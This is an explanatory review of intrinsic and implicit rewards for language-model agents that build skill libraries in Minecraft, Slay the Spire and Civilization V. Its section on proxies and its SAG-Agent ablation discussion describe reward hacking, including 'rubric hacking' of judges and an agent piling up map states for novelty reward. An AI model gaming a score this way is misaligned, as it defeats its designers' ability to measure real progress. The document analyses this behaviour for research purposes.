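# Rewarding self-taught skills in language-model agents: diversity, efficiency and outcome consistency

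## Agents that build their own skills, and rewards that need no task

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to act over many steps in an environment such as a game, a web browser or a computer's file system. Some agents save procedures that worked, called skills, and reuse them later. Most systems decide which skills to keep by checking whether they helped with an assigned task. A smaller group instead rates each skill on how much it differs from the agent's existing skills, how short its action sequence is, and whether its observed effect matches its description. Whether such ratings can replace a task score is partly a new question about language models and partly an old one from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward.

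### Skills, descriptors and libraries

An agent observes, chooses an action, and observes again. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write this cycle as $o_t \rightarrow r_t \rightarrow a_t \rightarrow o_{t+1}$, where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (such as a screenshot), $r_t$ is the model's reasoning about it, $a_t$ is the action (such as a mouse click), and $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation (such as the screen after the click).

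An agent with no stored procedures has to repeat the whole cycle every time. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a coding agent that has fixed the same common kind of program crash a hundred times and treats the hundred-and-first as new, because what it worked out is lost with each session's text. A skill is a stored, reusable sequence of actions or piece of code, with a description of what it does, so the agent can avoid this repeated work.

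Suppose an agent plays a turn-based strategy game through screenshots and a mouse. It clicks a city's production button, then clicks an entry in the menu that opens, and the city starts building a monument. The agent can save those two clicks as a skill, along with the sentence "open the production menu and choose Monument". That sentence is the skill's descriptor, which states its intended effect in natural language. The saved skills that the agent can draw on make up its skill library.

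The descriptor helps the agent find the skill again, and an observer can check it against the skill's result. If the menu's order changes and the second click now starts a granary, the clicks still run without error, so an observer can detect the failure only by comparing the descriptor with the screen.

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. $C$ tests whether the skill applies to the current situation and goal. $\pi$ is the policy, a rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. $T$ is the condition for stopping, and $R$ is the interface through which the agent calls the skill by name. For the monument skill, $C$ holds when the player has selected a city, $\pi$ is the pair of clicks, and $T$ holds once the production panel shows the monument. The definition adapts an older idea from reinforcement learning called options, which are actions that last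 several steps. Each option has its own starting conditions, policy and ending, but nothing that corresponds to $R$.

The change in the library matters most here. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, writes it as $\mathcal{L}_t \rightarrow \mathcal{L}_{t+1}$ and uses it to separate skills from ordinary tools. The same Python function is a tool if a programmer supplies it, and a skill if the agent proposes, checks, revises and maintains it. Research on such libraries is very new. Of the 124 papers in Li's main set, which closes at the end of May 2026, 103 date from 2026.

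### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point for code libraries in language-model agents. Its agent played Minecraft, a game with no fixed end goal. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and its skills were JavaScript functions with names such as `craftStoneShovel`. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, wrote a description of each new function, and the system turned that description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For each new task, the system searched these embeddings and gave GPT-4 the five closest skills.

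In Voyager, GPT-4 proposed each task itself instead of working from a list. Its standing instruction was to discover as many diverse things as possible, and it based each proposal on the agent's inventory, surroundings and record of successes and failures. It then wrote a program, the game ran it, and GPT-4 used any error messages to rewrite the program. After each attempt, a second instance of GPT-4 used the agent's current state to judge whether the program had achieved the task. Voyager added successful programs to its library. Otherwise, the second instance wrote a critique for the next attempt, and after four unsuccessful rounds the agent moved on to another task.

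This second instance is a judge, a model that reads a description and an outcome and decides whether they match or whether there was progress. Li and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) obscure this by listing Voyager's check as a unit test, meaning code that tests other code. Running the function did expose bugs, but the decision to store it depended on a language model's judgement.

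When Wang and colleagues removed the judge, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items. But the judge occasionally failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had killed a spider.

The evidence for the skill library is more mixed than the paper's headline results suggest. Voyager took 11 prompting rounds on average to reach stone tools with the library and 9 without it. The library's advantage appeared only with later tools. Voyager reached iron tools in 21 rounds with the library and 29 without, and it reached diamond tools in one of three runs with the library and in none without, though three runs per condition is a small sample. The better evidence comes from new tasks in a fresh world, where Voyager crafted a diamond pickaxe in 19 rounds with its library and 36 without. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, an agent with no skill store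 of its own. AutoGPT then completed 4 of 12 attempts at the new tasks, having completed none before.

*SkillEarth* (2026) traces the development of agent skills from Voyager's stored code to Anthropic's Agent Skills standard, which packages skills as portable files. Much of the work since Voyager has kept its process of proposing, checking and storing.

Voyager had no outside score, but GPT-4 gave it plenty of guidance by using its knowledge of Minecraft to put tasks in a sensible order. When the tasks came in a random order, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items, a larger drop than when the judge was removed. Jiang and colleagues, whose literature search ran to February 2025, conclude that "fully autonomous discovery remains rare". They found that even systems built for exploration typically rely on some human guidance to define progress.

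Badhe and colleagues, writing in August 2026, describe much the same gap in harder environments. In a large software repository or a full desktop operating system, an agent that explores without guidance almost never completes a task, so it has nothing to turn into a first skill. They think it can't get past this without human demonstrations or a heavily shaped sequence of tasks. Both claims are survey writers' judgements and not counts, but some measurements support the concern. Jiang and colleagues report results from SkillsBench, a set of 86 tasks with automatic checks, in which skills curated by people raised agents' pass rate by 16.2 percentage points and skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. The models, from early 2026, wrote those skills without practising them first, so the result is less relevant to agents that try out a skill before saving it.

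### Rewards with and without a task

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number the learner receives as it acts, and the learner changes its policy to increase the expected total. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* that much of the field relies on the "reward hypothesis", the assumption that maximising this total can express anything we mean by a goal.

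A task reward comes from outside the agent and measures how well it did a given task. In the strategy game, it might be the final score or whether the agent won. It measures exactly what the designer cares about, but it can arrive hundreds of turns after the click that mattered, and in many environments nobody has written one.

An intrinsic reward needs no task. The agent computes it from its own experience, for example from how novel a situation is or how badly it predicted what came next. One that Lintunen and colleagues discuss, called RIDE, rewards an action for the change it causes:

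$$R = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

The function $\phi$ turns a state of the environment into a list of numbers and is trained to leave out whatever the agent cannot affect. The numerator is the size of the change in this representation from one state to the next, and $N(s_{t+1})$ counts the agent's visits to the new state. If opening the production menu changes the representation by 6 units, the agent earns 6 on the first visit and 1 on the thirty-sixth, regardless of what the menu is for.

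When there is no task reward, an agent can infer a score for a skill from the changes it observes in the environment. This score is an implicit reward. For example, after running the monument skill, the agent compares the screens before and after and scores the skill highly if a monument has appeared in the production panel. The Bottom-Up Agent, a game-playing system, learns from an implicit reward.

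The border between intrinsic and implicit reward is not sharp, since RIDE also measures change. The useful distinction is whether the reward depends on what the change means. Lintunen and colleagues describe intrinsic rewards as comparing quantities inside the agent regardless of their meaning. A language model that looks at two screenshots and decides that the city is now building a monument is interpreting the change, using what it learned in training about cities, monuments and strategy games. An agent can therefore have considerable task knowledge even without a task reward.

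### Where a score acts

A score can influence which skill an agent runs, which skills it keeps, and how training updates its weights, the numbers in the model that determine its behaviour. The same scoring formula can work well for one of these uses and badly for another.

Errors in a score do the least harm when the score is used to choose which skill to run. Zhou and colleagues separate retrieval, which cuts a large library down to a few candidates, from selection, which picks among them. A score used for selection ranks perhaps five skills. If it ranks a bad one first, the agent loses a step or two, but the library is unchanged and the agent can choose differently after seeing the result in its next observation.

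Deciding which skills to keep has longer-lasting consequences. Li calls this check the selection pressure that determines which generated skills enter the library. The same score is used to judge every candidate. A bad skill that passes stays available for all later choices and can become a component of other skills, while a good skill that fails is lost. Some systems can undo mistakes. Li describes one called PSN, which reverses a reorganisation of its skills if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. But that safeguard needs a measure of task success, which an agent without a task reward doesn't have.

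Rewards have the strongest effect when they update the model's weights. Most skill systems avoid such updates, and *Skill-R1* (2026) describes the common practice as retrieving, running and revising skills while the underlying model stays fixed. Where developers do train the model by reinforcement learning, Badhe and colleagues put the training needed at between 10,000 and 1,000,000 steps of interaction, compared with one to five example runs for a model that writes a skill from what it has seen. Each update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever raised the score, even by accident, and developers can't remove the unwanted behavior by deleting an entry from a skill library. Li makes the related point that when systems first collect skills in files and later train them into the weights, a noisy library produces noisy training targets, and training compresses the mistakes along with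 the discoveries.

Suppose each skill's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 5 skills then has an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations, and the best of 10,000 about 2.7. True quality rises by the same amount here, so harder selection still helps. It stops helping when a few candidates have enormous errors, such as a useless skill that the judge scores very highly, because a wide search will find them. Training makes this worse by shifting the model towards producing candidates with errors that inflate their scores.

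### Proxies, gaming and drift

All of these scores are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of what the designer wants. For example, the number of clicks in a skill is a proxy for the time and computation needed to use it.

Gaming, also known as reward hacking, means getting a high score without the quality that the score was meant to measure. A skill that moves the cursor one inch, with the descriptor "move the cursor one inch", is short and perfectly accurate but useless to the player. An agent can game a score without intending to cheat, because a filter that keeps high scorers will collect such skills if the agent happens to generate them. Jiang and colleagues warn that agents practising without outside verification may settle on procedures that succeed by exploiting quirks of the environment. Li finds that judges can assess more kinds of skill than a test can, but are also open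 to "rubric hacking", in which a skill satisfies the wording of the marking criteria and little else.

Drift is a change over time in what a score rewards, although the scoring rule stays the same. A score for being unlike the stored skills may favour "found a new city" when the library is nearly empty, and an eccentric way of closing a menu once the library holds all the obvious moves. The agent causes this drift itself, because every skill it stores changes the score the next one will get. Li uses the word more broadly, to cover outside changes in tasks, tools and models that continue until a skill that still runs does the wrong thing.

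## The three-part reward as proposed and as built

The Bottom-Up Agent, released in May 2025, adds scores for diversity, efficiency and outcome consistency into a single reward. It plays the commercial video games Slay the Spire, in which the player fights up through a tower with a deck of cards, and Civilization V, in which the player builds an empire turn by turn. The agent sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse. It starts with an empty skill library, and its prompts don't include the game's name.

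The developers contrast their agent with what they call top-down agents, for which people write the goals, workflow and available commands in advance. They include Voyager in this group because it relied on prompts written for Minecraft and on commands that ordinary players don't have. They wanted an agent that learns what its clicks do by trying them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does the reasoning, with separate prompts for choosing, describing, judging and rewriting skills.

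### The reward on paper

A skill here is a sequence of basic actions, $\sigma = (a_1, \dots, a_k)$, where each $a_i$ is something like a click, a drag or a key press. When the agent runs a skill of $k$ actions from the screen $x_t$, it collects the screens that follow, $\mathcal{T} = (x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+k})$. GPT-4o writes the descriptor $d_\sigma$ from the starting screen, the actions and these later screens, so the agent states the intended effect only after seeing the outcome. The reward for the skill, given the library $\mathcal{S}$, is

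$$R_{\text{skill}} = R_{\text{diversity}} + R_{\text{efficiency}} + R_{\text{semantics}}$$

The diversity term compares the skill's meaning with that of the skills in $\mathcal{S}$, the efficiency term penalises needless or repeated actions in $\sigma$, and the consistency term, $R_{\text{semantics}}$, compares $d_\sigma$ with $\mathcal{T}$. The sum does not include the game's score or whether the agent wins.

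The developers describe diversity and efficiency in words and give no formula for either. Suppose the library already holds the two-click skill that orders a monument, and the agent finds a two-click skill that orders a granary. The descriptors are nearly alike and the clicks differ in one position, but the two buildings do different things for a city. The granary skill could score high or low on diversity, depending on whether an engineer compares descriptors, clicks or effects. For efficiency, the engineer has to decide how much each extra click lowers the score. The three terms are also added without weights, so how much each one counts depends on its numerical scale, which the developers do not specify.

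The goal for the whole library is

$$\max_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim \mathcal{X},\; \sigma \sim \mathcal{S}} \left[ R_{\text{skill}}(\sigma, \mathcal{S}, x_t, \mathcal{T}) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible screens. In words, the best library is the one whose skills earn the highest average reward across the screens the agent may meet. Because this is an average, a larger library earns nothing for its size. If every skill is equally likely to come up, three skills that earn 2 each give an average of 2. Adding a fourth that earns 1 lowers the average to 1.75, even if the fourth is the agent's only way to end a turn. Taken literally, the objective favours a small library of high scorers. But the agent never maximises it directly. It follows a procedure that adds, chooses and removes skills one at a time.

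### How the agent builds its library

At each step the agent takes a screenshot and has GPT-4o pick the stored skills that might suit it. If GPT-4o finds none, as always happens at the start, the agent builds a new one.

A click could land on any pixel, so the agent first runs the Segment Anything Model, an image model that outlines the objects in a picture, to find buttons, cards and units to click. It then tries one random action. GPT-4o receives the action and the screens before and after it, identifies which element the click hit and what changed, and either gives the skill a name and a descriptor or reports that the action was meaningless. If there was a recognisable effect, the skill enters the library and the search stops. Otherwise the agent adds another random action and tries again, until the sequence reaches a maximum length.

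The developers' account of this step isn't quite consistent. In their pseudocode, the agent lengthens a sequence only after it has failed to change anything, but in their written description, the agent appends actions to a skill that already works. The first click of the monument skill opens the production menu, which is a visible change. Under the pseudocode, the agent would store that click as a skill, stop, and perhaps later learn "choose Monument" as a separate one-click skill. Under the written description, it could go on to join the two clicks. The developers show longer skills in both games that grew out of shorter ones, so the written description is probably closer to the agent they ran.

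If GPT-4o finds suitable skills in the library, the agent chooses among them by Monte Carlo tree search. This method estimates each option's value from repeated trials, giving more trials to options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Here the values come from the implicit reward.

After the skill runs, GPT-4o scores it. The agent drops skills that keep scoring badly. When too few usable skills remain, it has GPT-4o rewrite one using the screen, the actions and the result, and it keeps the new version only if it does better. The design also lets many agents share a library over the internet and remove a skill once it has scored badly for several of them. The experiments used only one agent, so they didn't test this.

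### One term out of three

In the agent that played the games, the diversity and efficiency terms don't exist. The developers write that they used only the semantic reward to evaluate skills, and they computed it as

$$R_{\text{semantics}} = M(p^{\text{differ}}, \sigma, x_t, x_{t+1})$$

where $M$ is GPT-4o and $p^{\text{differ}}$ is a prompt for comparing the screen before the skill with the screen after it.

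The working version still differs from the consistency term in the original formula, which compared the descriptor, $d_\sigma$, with all the screens that followed. It takes the actions and two screenshots, but not the descriptor. The developers call the visual difference between the screenshots a proxy for the semantic reward, but it is a loose one. If a reordered menu makes the monument skill start a granary, a score for matching the descriptor should fall, while a score for visible change should stay the same. GPT-4o might still notice the granary and lower the skill's score, but the formula doesn't include the descriptor for it to compare against.

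The proxy can also undervalue useful actions. The developers point out that defensive preparations and long-term setups often change the screen only slightly, or much later, so the agent may give them no credit.

The procedure still reflects the aims behind the two missing terms. The agent favours short skills because it tries single actions before pairs and pairs before triples, and stops at the first sequence with a recognisable effect. But this preference applies only when the agent discovers a skill. A clumsy seven-click skill is not penalised for its length once it is in the library. The developers say that a rewritten skill can replace an old one if it is more efficient, but the pseudocode has no measure of efficiency.

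A clean-up step supports variety. From time to time the agent gives GPT-4o its recent skills along with the existing groups, and GPT-4o merges the skills that do the same thing. This stops the library filling up with near-identical skills, such as clicks on the same button recorded a few pixels apart. But a skill that is very different from the others gets no more credit than one that is slightly different. The agent also searches for new skills only when nothing in the library suits the current screen, so it explores mostly in situations that the library doesn't yet cover.

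One advantage of handling these aims this way is that a merging step removes a redundant skill whatever its length. In a summed reward, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another, so a redundant skill could be kept because it is very short.

### Results in the two games

The developers compared the agent with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and UI-TARS-1.5, an open-source model that operates screen interfaces, all playing without a skill library. Each played once with no information about the game and once with a page of rules, controls and advice, such as not to declare war early in Civilization V. The protocol allowed three episodes per game, with at most 1,000 steps in each.

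| Agent | Game advice | Slay the Spire: floors | Slay the Spire: score | Civilization V: turns | Civilization V: technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 8 | 46 | 13 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | Yes | 1 | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | No | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Yes | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Bottom-Up Agent | No | 13 | 81 | 50 | 8 |

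The Bottom-Up Agent got further than every baseline in both games, including those given advice, but it still played badly by human standards. A full climb in Slay the Spire is about 50 floors, and the agent's character died at step 301. Its nation in Civilization V fell to a computer opponent at step 232. These results date from 2025 and come from a 2024 model, and *AlphaDefect* (2026) has since described expert-level play of the sequel, Slay the Spire 2.

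We can't infer much about the reward from the margin over the baselines, because the baselines also lacked stored skills and tree search. The developers say the main difficulty is carrying out two or three precise actions in a row, such as dragging a card onto a monster. The baselines could read the screen but kept failing to carry out the right action. UI-TARS-1.5 could even describe the correct next move and then click in the wrong place. Replaying a recorded sequence of clicks that has already worked avoids that problem, regardless of which score was used to add it to the library. Testing the reward would require changing only the score while keeping the library and search the same, and the experiments don't include that comparison.

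Because the agent started from scratch, it typically needed 2 to 2.5 times as many interactions as the baselines with advice to make the same progress.

Two of the measures are also biased toward this kind of agent. One is the responsive rate, the share of skill runs that visibly change the game. The Bottom-Up Agent reached 98.56% in Slay the Spire and 92.27% in Civilization V, but it only stores skills that visibly changed the game when first tried, so the rate measures nearly the same thing the agent already filters for. A library whose only skills opened and closed a menu would score close to 100%. The rate does show that recorded clicks keep working on later screens, which is useful when buttons move, but it is a much weaker measure of how well an agent plays. UI-TARS-1.5 with advice reached 93.00% in Civilization V, slightly above the Bottom-Up Agent, but lasted only 10 turns.

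The number of turns played has a different weakness: it rises whenever the agent ends a turn, even if the agent did nothing useful first. The game limits this a little by requiring certain choices before a turn can end, such as what a city should build. Weak nations also eventually fall, which limits the count further. The number of technologies researched is a better measure of planning, but it also rises with turns because cities produce research automatically. The Bottom-Up Agent researched 8 technologies in 50 turns, or one every 6.3 turns, and Claude 3.7 with advice researched 3 in 17, or one every 5.7. Later technologies take more research, so Claude's faster pace doesn't prove better play, but most of the Bottom-Up Agent's lead in technologies comes from lasting longer.

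### What the short runs can show

The developers also tested the agent in Slay the Spire with one part removed at a time. The full agent cleared 6 floors and scored 36. Without the filter that requires a visible change, it cleared 5 floors and scored 33. Without descriptors, it cleared 5 and scored 22. Without tree search, it cleared 1 and scored 5.

Slay the Spire randomizes its level layouts and the cards it deals, so luck alone can easily change how far a run gets by a floor. The agent's developers acknowledge that such games are hard to reset to the same starting conditions, which adds a lot of variance, but they report only one figure per version, with no measure of spread. The full agent's figures, including the $2.66 cost, match those from the first 100-step round of a separate experiment on library growth, so they very probably come from a single run.

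A one-floor gap between single runs isn't enough to show that the filter helps. The responsive rate allows a rough check because it averages over many actions. It was 93.1% with the filter and 89.3% without it. If each figure comes from about 100 independent skill runs, the difference of just under 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance would often produce a gap this large. The developers also write that removing the filter increases token use (the amount of text the model processes), but the run without it cost $2.53, slightly less than the full agent's run.

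The evidence for tree search is much stronger. Without it, the responsive rate fell to 64.5%, a drop of about five standard errors on the same assumptions, and the agent stalled on the first floor. Tree search ranks skills by their implicit reward, so this is indirect evidence that GPT-4o's judgements carry some useful information. It isn't conclusive, because the search also makes the agent try neglected skills, which could help even if the scores were poor. None of these experiments tests the diversity or efficiency terms, because the agent had neither.

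In the experiment on library growth, the agent played four rounds of 100 steps, starting each round with the library from the previous one. It added 118 skills, and pruning by score removed only 7. Most of the selection therefore happened when skills entered the library, where the only requirement was a recognisable effect. The number of floors rose from 6 to 7 to 8 and stayed at 8, while the game score rose from 36 to 41 to 53 and then fell to 48. The developers also found that the agent used a few skills often and most rarely.

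The skills are recordings of fixed clicks. The agent can't combine "build a monument" and "build a granary" into one skill with the building as a setting, and nothing it learns in one game works in the other. The developers say they avoided settings such as the position of a button because these are specific to one game, and they wanted prompts that would work unchanged in any game.

### SAG-Agent's four-term reward

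In *SAG-Agent*, Tang, Long and colleagues (2025) kept the Bottom-Up Agent's definition of a skill, its two games and its use of GPT-4o. They argued that the original agent explored inefficiently and that its reward for visible changes gave no credit to setup moves whose benefits come later. To address this, they gave the agent a map of its own experience, which they call a state-action graph.

Each point on the map is a screen. The agent measures how similar two screens are using CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers, with 1 as the maximum similarity. If a new screen's similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.95, the agent treats them as the same state. Between 0.88 and 0.95, it keeps both and links them as similar. An arrow from one state to another records a skill that once made that transition. When the agent reaches a state, it gathers the skills that worked from similar states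 and samples up to five. If all of them fail, it falls back on GPT-4o and a tree search, much as the Bottom-Up Agent did. In one battle, the first skill it sampled, "Use Defend Card in Battle", failed because the agent couldn't ground it on the screen, and the next, "Quick Attack Sequence", worked with two clicks.

Each arrow has a weight, which combines what the skill changed on the screen with how well it has done before:

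$$w = \text{sigmoid}\left(0.7\,\Delta + 0.3\,\frac{\phi}{\phi + 5}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the fraction of pixels that changed, $\phi$ is the skill's fitness, a running record of its effectiveness, and the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues included fitness so that an important setup move could earn a high weight even if it changed little on screen. With their numbers, though, a skill that changes 2% of the pixels can't get above 0.58, however high its fitness, while a skill that changes 90% of them gets 0.65 with a fitness of zero. The heaviest arrow they name, "Adopt Policy Action", has a weight of 0.6776, which by the formula requires a change in at least 63% of the pixels. They present this weight as a sign of strategic focus, but it could equally reflect a menu that covers most of the screen.

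The reward has four terms:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{progress}} + R_{\text{semantics}} + R_{\text{state}} + R_{\text{novel}}$$

GPT-4o supplies $R_{\text{progress}}$ by judging whether the skill moved the game forward. It also supplies $R_{\text{semantics}}$, by judging whether the observed result matches the skill's predicted effect, which restores the comparison that the Bottom-Up Agent had left out of its working version. The map supplies $R_{\text{state}}$ and $R_{\text{novel}}$. For a skill that leads from state $v_i$ to state $v_j$,

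$$R_{\text{state}} = V(v_j) - V(v_i)$$

where $V(v)$ is the sum of the weights on all arrows leaving $v$. The novelty reward is 1.000 if $v_j$ is a new state and 0.015 if the agent already has it on the map.

This sum has no efficiency term, and $R_{\text{novel}}$ replaces diversity with a reward for reaching a new screen, whether or not the skill is new. Opening a city's production menu with a click the agent has used many times earns 1.000 if the menu looks unfamiliar this time, while an original sequence of actions earns 0.015 if it ends on a familiar screen.

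The state-value term is meant to encourage setup moves, on the idea that a good position has many valuable skills leading out of it. But as long as the fitness values aren't negative, every arrow's weight lies between 0.50 and 0.73, so $V$ depends mostly on the number of arrows. A state scores highly when the agent has already done many different things from it, so $V$ measures familiarity as much as strategic promise.

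This also makes the two map terms conflict. A new state has no arrows leaving it, so its $V$ is zero. If the agent moves there from a state with two stored skills, $R_{\text{state}}$ lowers the reward by between 1.0 and 1.46, which cancels the whole novelty bonus.

### SAG-Agent's results and ablations

In an earlier version that called the system KG-Agent, Tang and colleagues reported 16 floors and a score of 112 in Slay the Spire, against 13 and 81 for the Bottom-Up Agent. In Civilization V, KG-Agent played 115 turns and researched 15 technologies, against 50 and 8. It cost less per 100 steps, at $2.10 against $2.40 in Slay the Spire and $2.80 against $3.00 in Civilization V. KG-Agent lost its Slay the Spire run at step 210.

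The turn count again calls for caution. Tang and colleagues cite "Advance Turn", which earned a total reward of 2.038 with no measurable change on the screen, as a case where the reward captures strategic value that a viewer would miss. But this skill also raises the turn count more directly than any other.

They too ran four rounds of 100 steps, this time in Civilization V, with the agent keeping its memory from one round to the next. The number of turns played rose from 65 in the first round to 98, 113 and 115. The agent added 77 skills in the first round, then 33, 7 and 4, and removed 7 in total. They interpret the levelling-off as convergence on a compact set of skills, but it would look the same if the agent had stopped finding anything new. Playing 115 turns in 100 steps is possible only if some steps ended more than one turn or if each round continued the previous game. If the rounds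 continued the same game, part of the rise in turns would come from longer play.

For the ablations they removed parts of the system in 100-step runs of Civilization V:

| Version | Skills | States on the map | Skill arrows | Similarity links | Turns | Technologies | Responsive rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76 | 26 | 37 | 226 | 65 | 10 | 0.89 | $3.00 |
| No merging or linking of similar states | 30 | 672 | 62 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 0.64 | $3.50 |
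| No novelty reward | 48 | 11 | 19 | 74 | 23 | 2 | 0.81 | $3.10 |
| No state-value reward | 57 | 20 | 33 | 110 | 39 | 4 | 0.87 | $3.20 |
| No novelty or state-value reward | 64 | 18 | 39 | 96 | 35 | 3 | 0.79 | $3.30 |
| No progress or semantics reward | 33 | 9 | 14 | 42 | 14 | 1 | 0.59 | $2.10 |

The full system's figures are identical to those of its first round in the four-round experiment, so this row, too, probably describes a single run. But every removal hurt performance, and the gaps are much larger than in the Bottom-Up Agent's ablations, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The order among the weaker versions is less certain.

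Of the four changes to the reward, removing GPT-4o's two judgements did the most harm, cutting the run from 65 turns to 14. An agent without a task reward seems to depend heavily on a model that already has some idea of what progress in a strategy game looks like. Tang and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation, that without these terms the total reward shrinks, every skill's fitness falls, and both skill selection and pruning get worse. If they are right, some of the damage comes from the smaller reward rather than the lost information. Replacing the two judgements with a constant of similar size would have separated these effects.

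With the novelty reward removed, the agent did better without the state-value reward (35 turns) than with it (23 turns). This may be because, under the formula, the state-value reward on its own penalises any move to an unseen state and draws the agent back to places it knows. The map in the 23-turn run grew to only 11 states. The 12-turn gap could also be chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

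The row without merging is the most striking. Every screen then counts as a new state, so the map grew to 672 states instead of 26, while the game reached 15 turns instead of 65. Tang and colleagues explain that the novelty reward kept rewarding the agent for each new entry on the map. The state-value reward was computed on a map broken into disconnected points. In their account, these signals misled GPT-4o into adding states at the expense of progress in the game. This would be gaming in the sense defined earlier, because the agent collects a reward for discovery without discovering anything.

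That explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. The agent finds its stored skills by looking up similar states, so removing the similarity links also removed its main way of reusing experience. That loss could have ruined the run even with a perfect reward. Switching off merging and the novelty reward together would have tested the explanation, but the table doesn't include such a run.

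A separate set of runs in Slay the Spire, which kept the links but varied the similarity thresholds, gives partial support. With the usual thresholds of 0.95 for merging and 0.88 for linking, the map had 29 states and the agent cleared 16 floors. Stricter thresholds of 0.99 and 0.90 produced 155 states and 12 floors, while looser ones of 0.85 and 0.80 produced only 4 states and 4 floors. With so few states, the agent rarely gets the novelty bonus and can hardly tell situations apart when it looks for a skill to reuse.

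## Diversity: scoring a skill by its difference from the library

The diversity term is larger the more a skill differs from those already in the library. Computing it requires choosing which features to compare and how to turn the comparison into a number. The Bottom-Up Agent's developers left both choices open, and SAG-Agent rewards new screens instead of new skills.

### Actions, descriptors and effects

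An engineer can compare two skills by their action sequences, by their descriptors, or by their effects, meaning the states of the environment they lead to. These comparisons often disagree. Take four candidates and compare each with the stored skill "open the production menu and choose Monument":

| Candidate | Actions | Descriptor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two clicks, described as "invest in the city's culture" | Identical | Very different | Identical |
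| A keyboard shortcut that opens the menu, then a click on Monument | Half different | Identical | Identical |
| The same menu, then a click on Granary | Half different | Similar | Different |
| The same two clicks, each three pixels further right | Slightly different | Identical | Identical |

Only the granary skill lets the agent do something it couldn't do before, and only comparing effects singles it out. Comparing descriptors makes the renamed monument skill look newest, while comparing actions makes the keyboard shortcut look as new as the granary skill.

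In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) focused on effects for a similar reason. They told simulated robots' skills apart by the states the robots visited and ignored their actions, because an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move.

Comparing skills by their effects takes more work than comparing their text, because the agent has to run the skill. A single run may also be misleading, since the same clicks can do different things in different cities. Comparing effects also rejects the keyboard shortcut as a duplicate, even though it would be useful if a game update moved the menu button.

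### Three ways to compute difference

Novelty search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program improves a population of candidates by varying them and selecting among them. It selects the candidates that behave most unusually and ignores progress towards any goal. The score for a behaviour $x$ is its average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours on record:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

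Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. Suppose three stored skills move a scout to map positions (0,0), (1,0) and (0,3), and $k$ is 2. A new skill that moves the scout to (4,0) is 3 and 4 units from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores their mean, 3.5. A skill that moves the scout to (1,1) is 1 and 1.41 units from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.2. If a behaviour must score above 2 to enter the archive, only the first skill is added.

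Using only the nearest neighbours matters because an average over all pairs can reward duplicates. Suppose four skills lie on a line of length 1. The average distance over all pairs is 0.67 if two skills sit at each end, but only 0.56 if the four are evenly spaced, whereas a nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ gives every duplicate zero. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, saw this problem when they trained a language model to recommend cities and rewarded the average distance between its answers. Two cities came to dominate its recommendations.

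Rewarding difference can lead to useful behaviour because that may be the only way to keep doing something new. A walking robot can fall over in a few ways, but once it has tried those, it has to stay upright to do anything different. In the best-known test of novelty search, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in an enclosed maze with dead ends that ran close to the goal. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection solved it in 4. Novelty search, which scored robots only on how far their final positions were from earlier ones, solved it in 39.

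The count bonus replaces distance with a tally:

$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent has already seen an outcome, including this time. The first monument earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the twenty-fifth earns 0.2. An agent that produces the same outcome 100 times collects about 18.6 in total, against 100 for an agent that produces 100 different outcomes. The bonus needs a rule for when two outcomes count as the same, and it treats all unseen outcomes as equally new, so a granary earns no more than a second kind of monument would.

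The reward in *Diversity Is All You Need*, known as DIAYN after the title's initials, asks whether an observer could guess which skill the agent is using:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

At the start of each episode, the system draws a skill number $z$ at random and passes it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $q(z \mid s)$ that skill $z$ produced each state $s$ the agent reaches. The reward is $\ln(q(z \mid s)/p(z))$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the right skill a 90% chance, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.25)$, or 1.28. If it gives all four skills the same chance, the reward is 0, and if it gives the right skill a 5% chance, the reward is −1.61.

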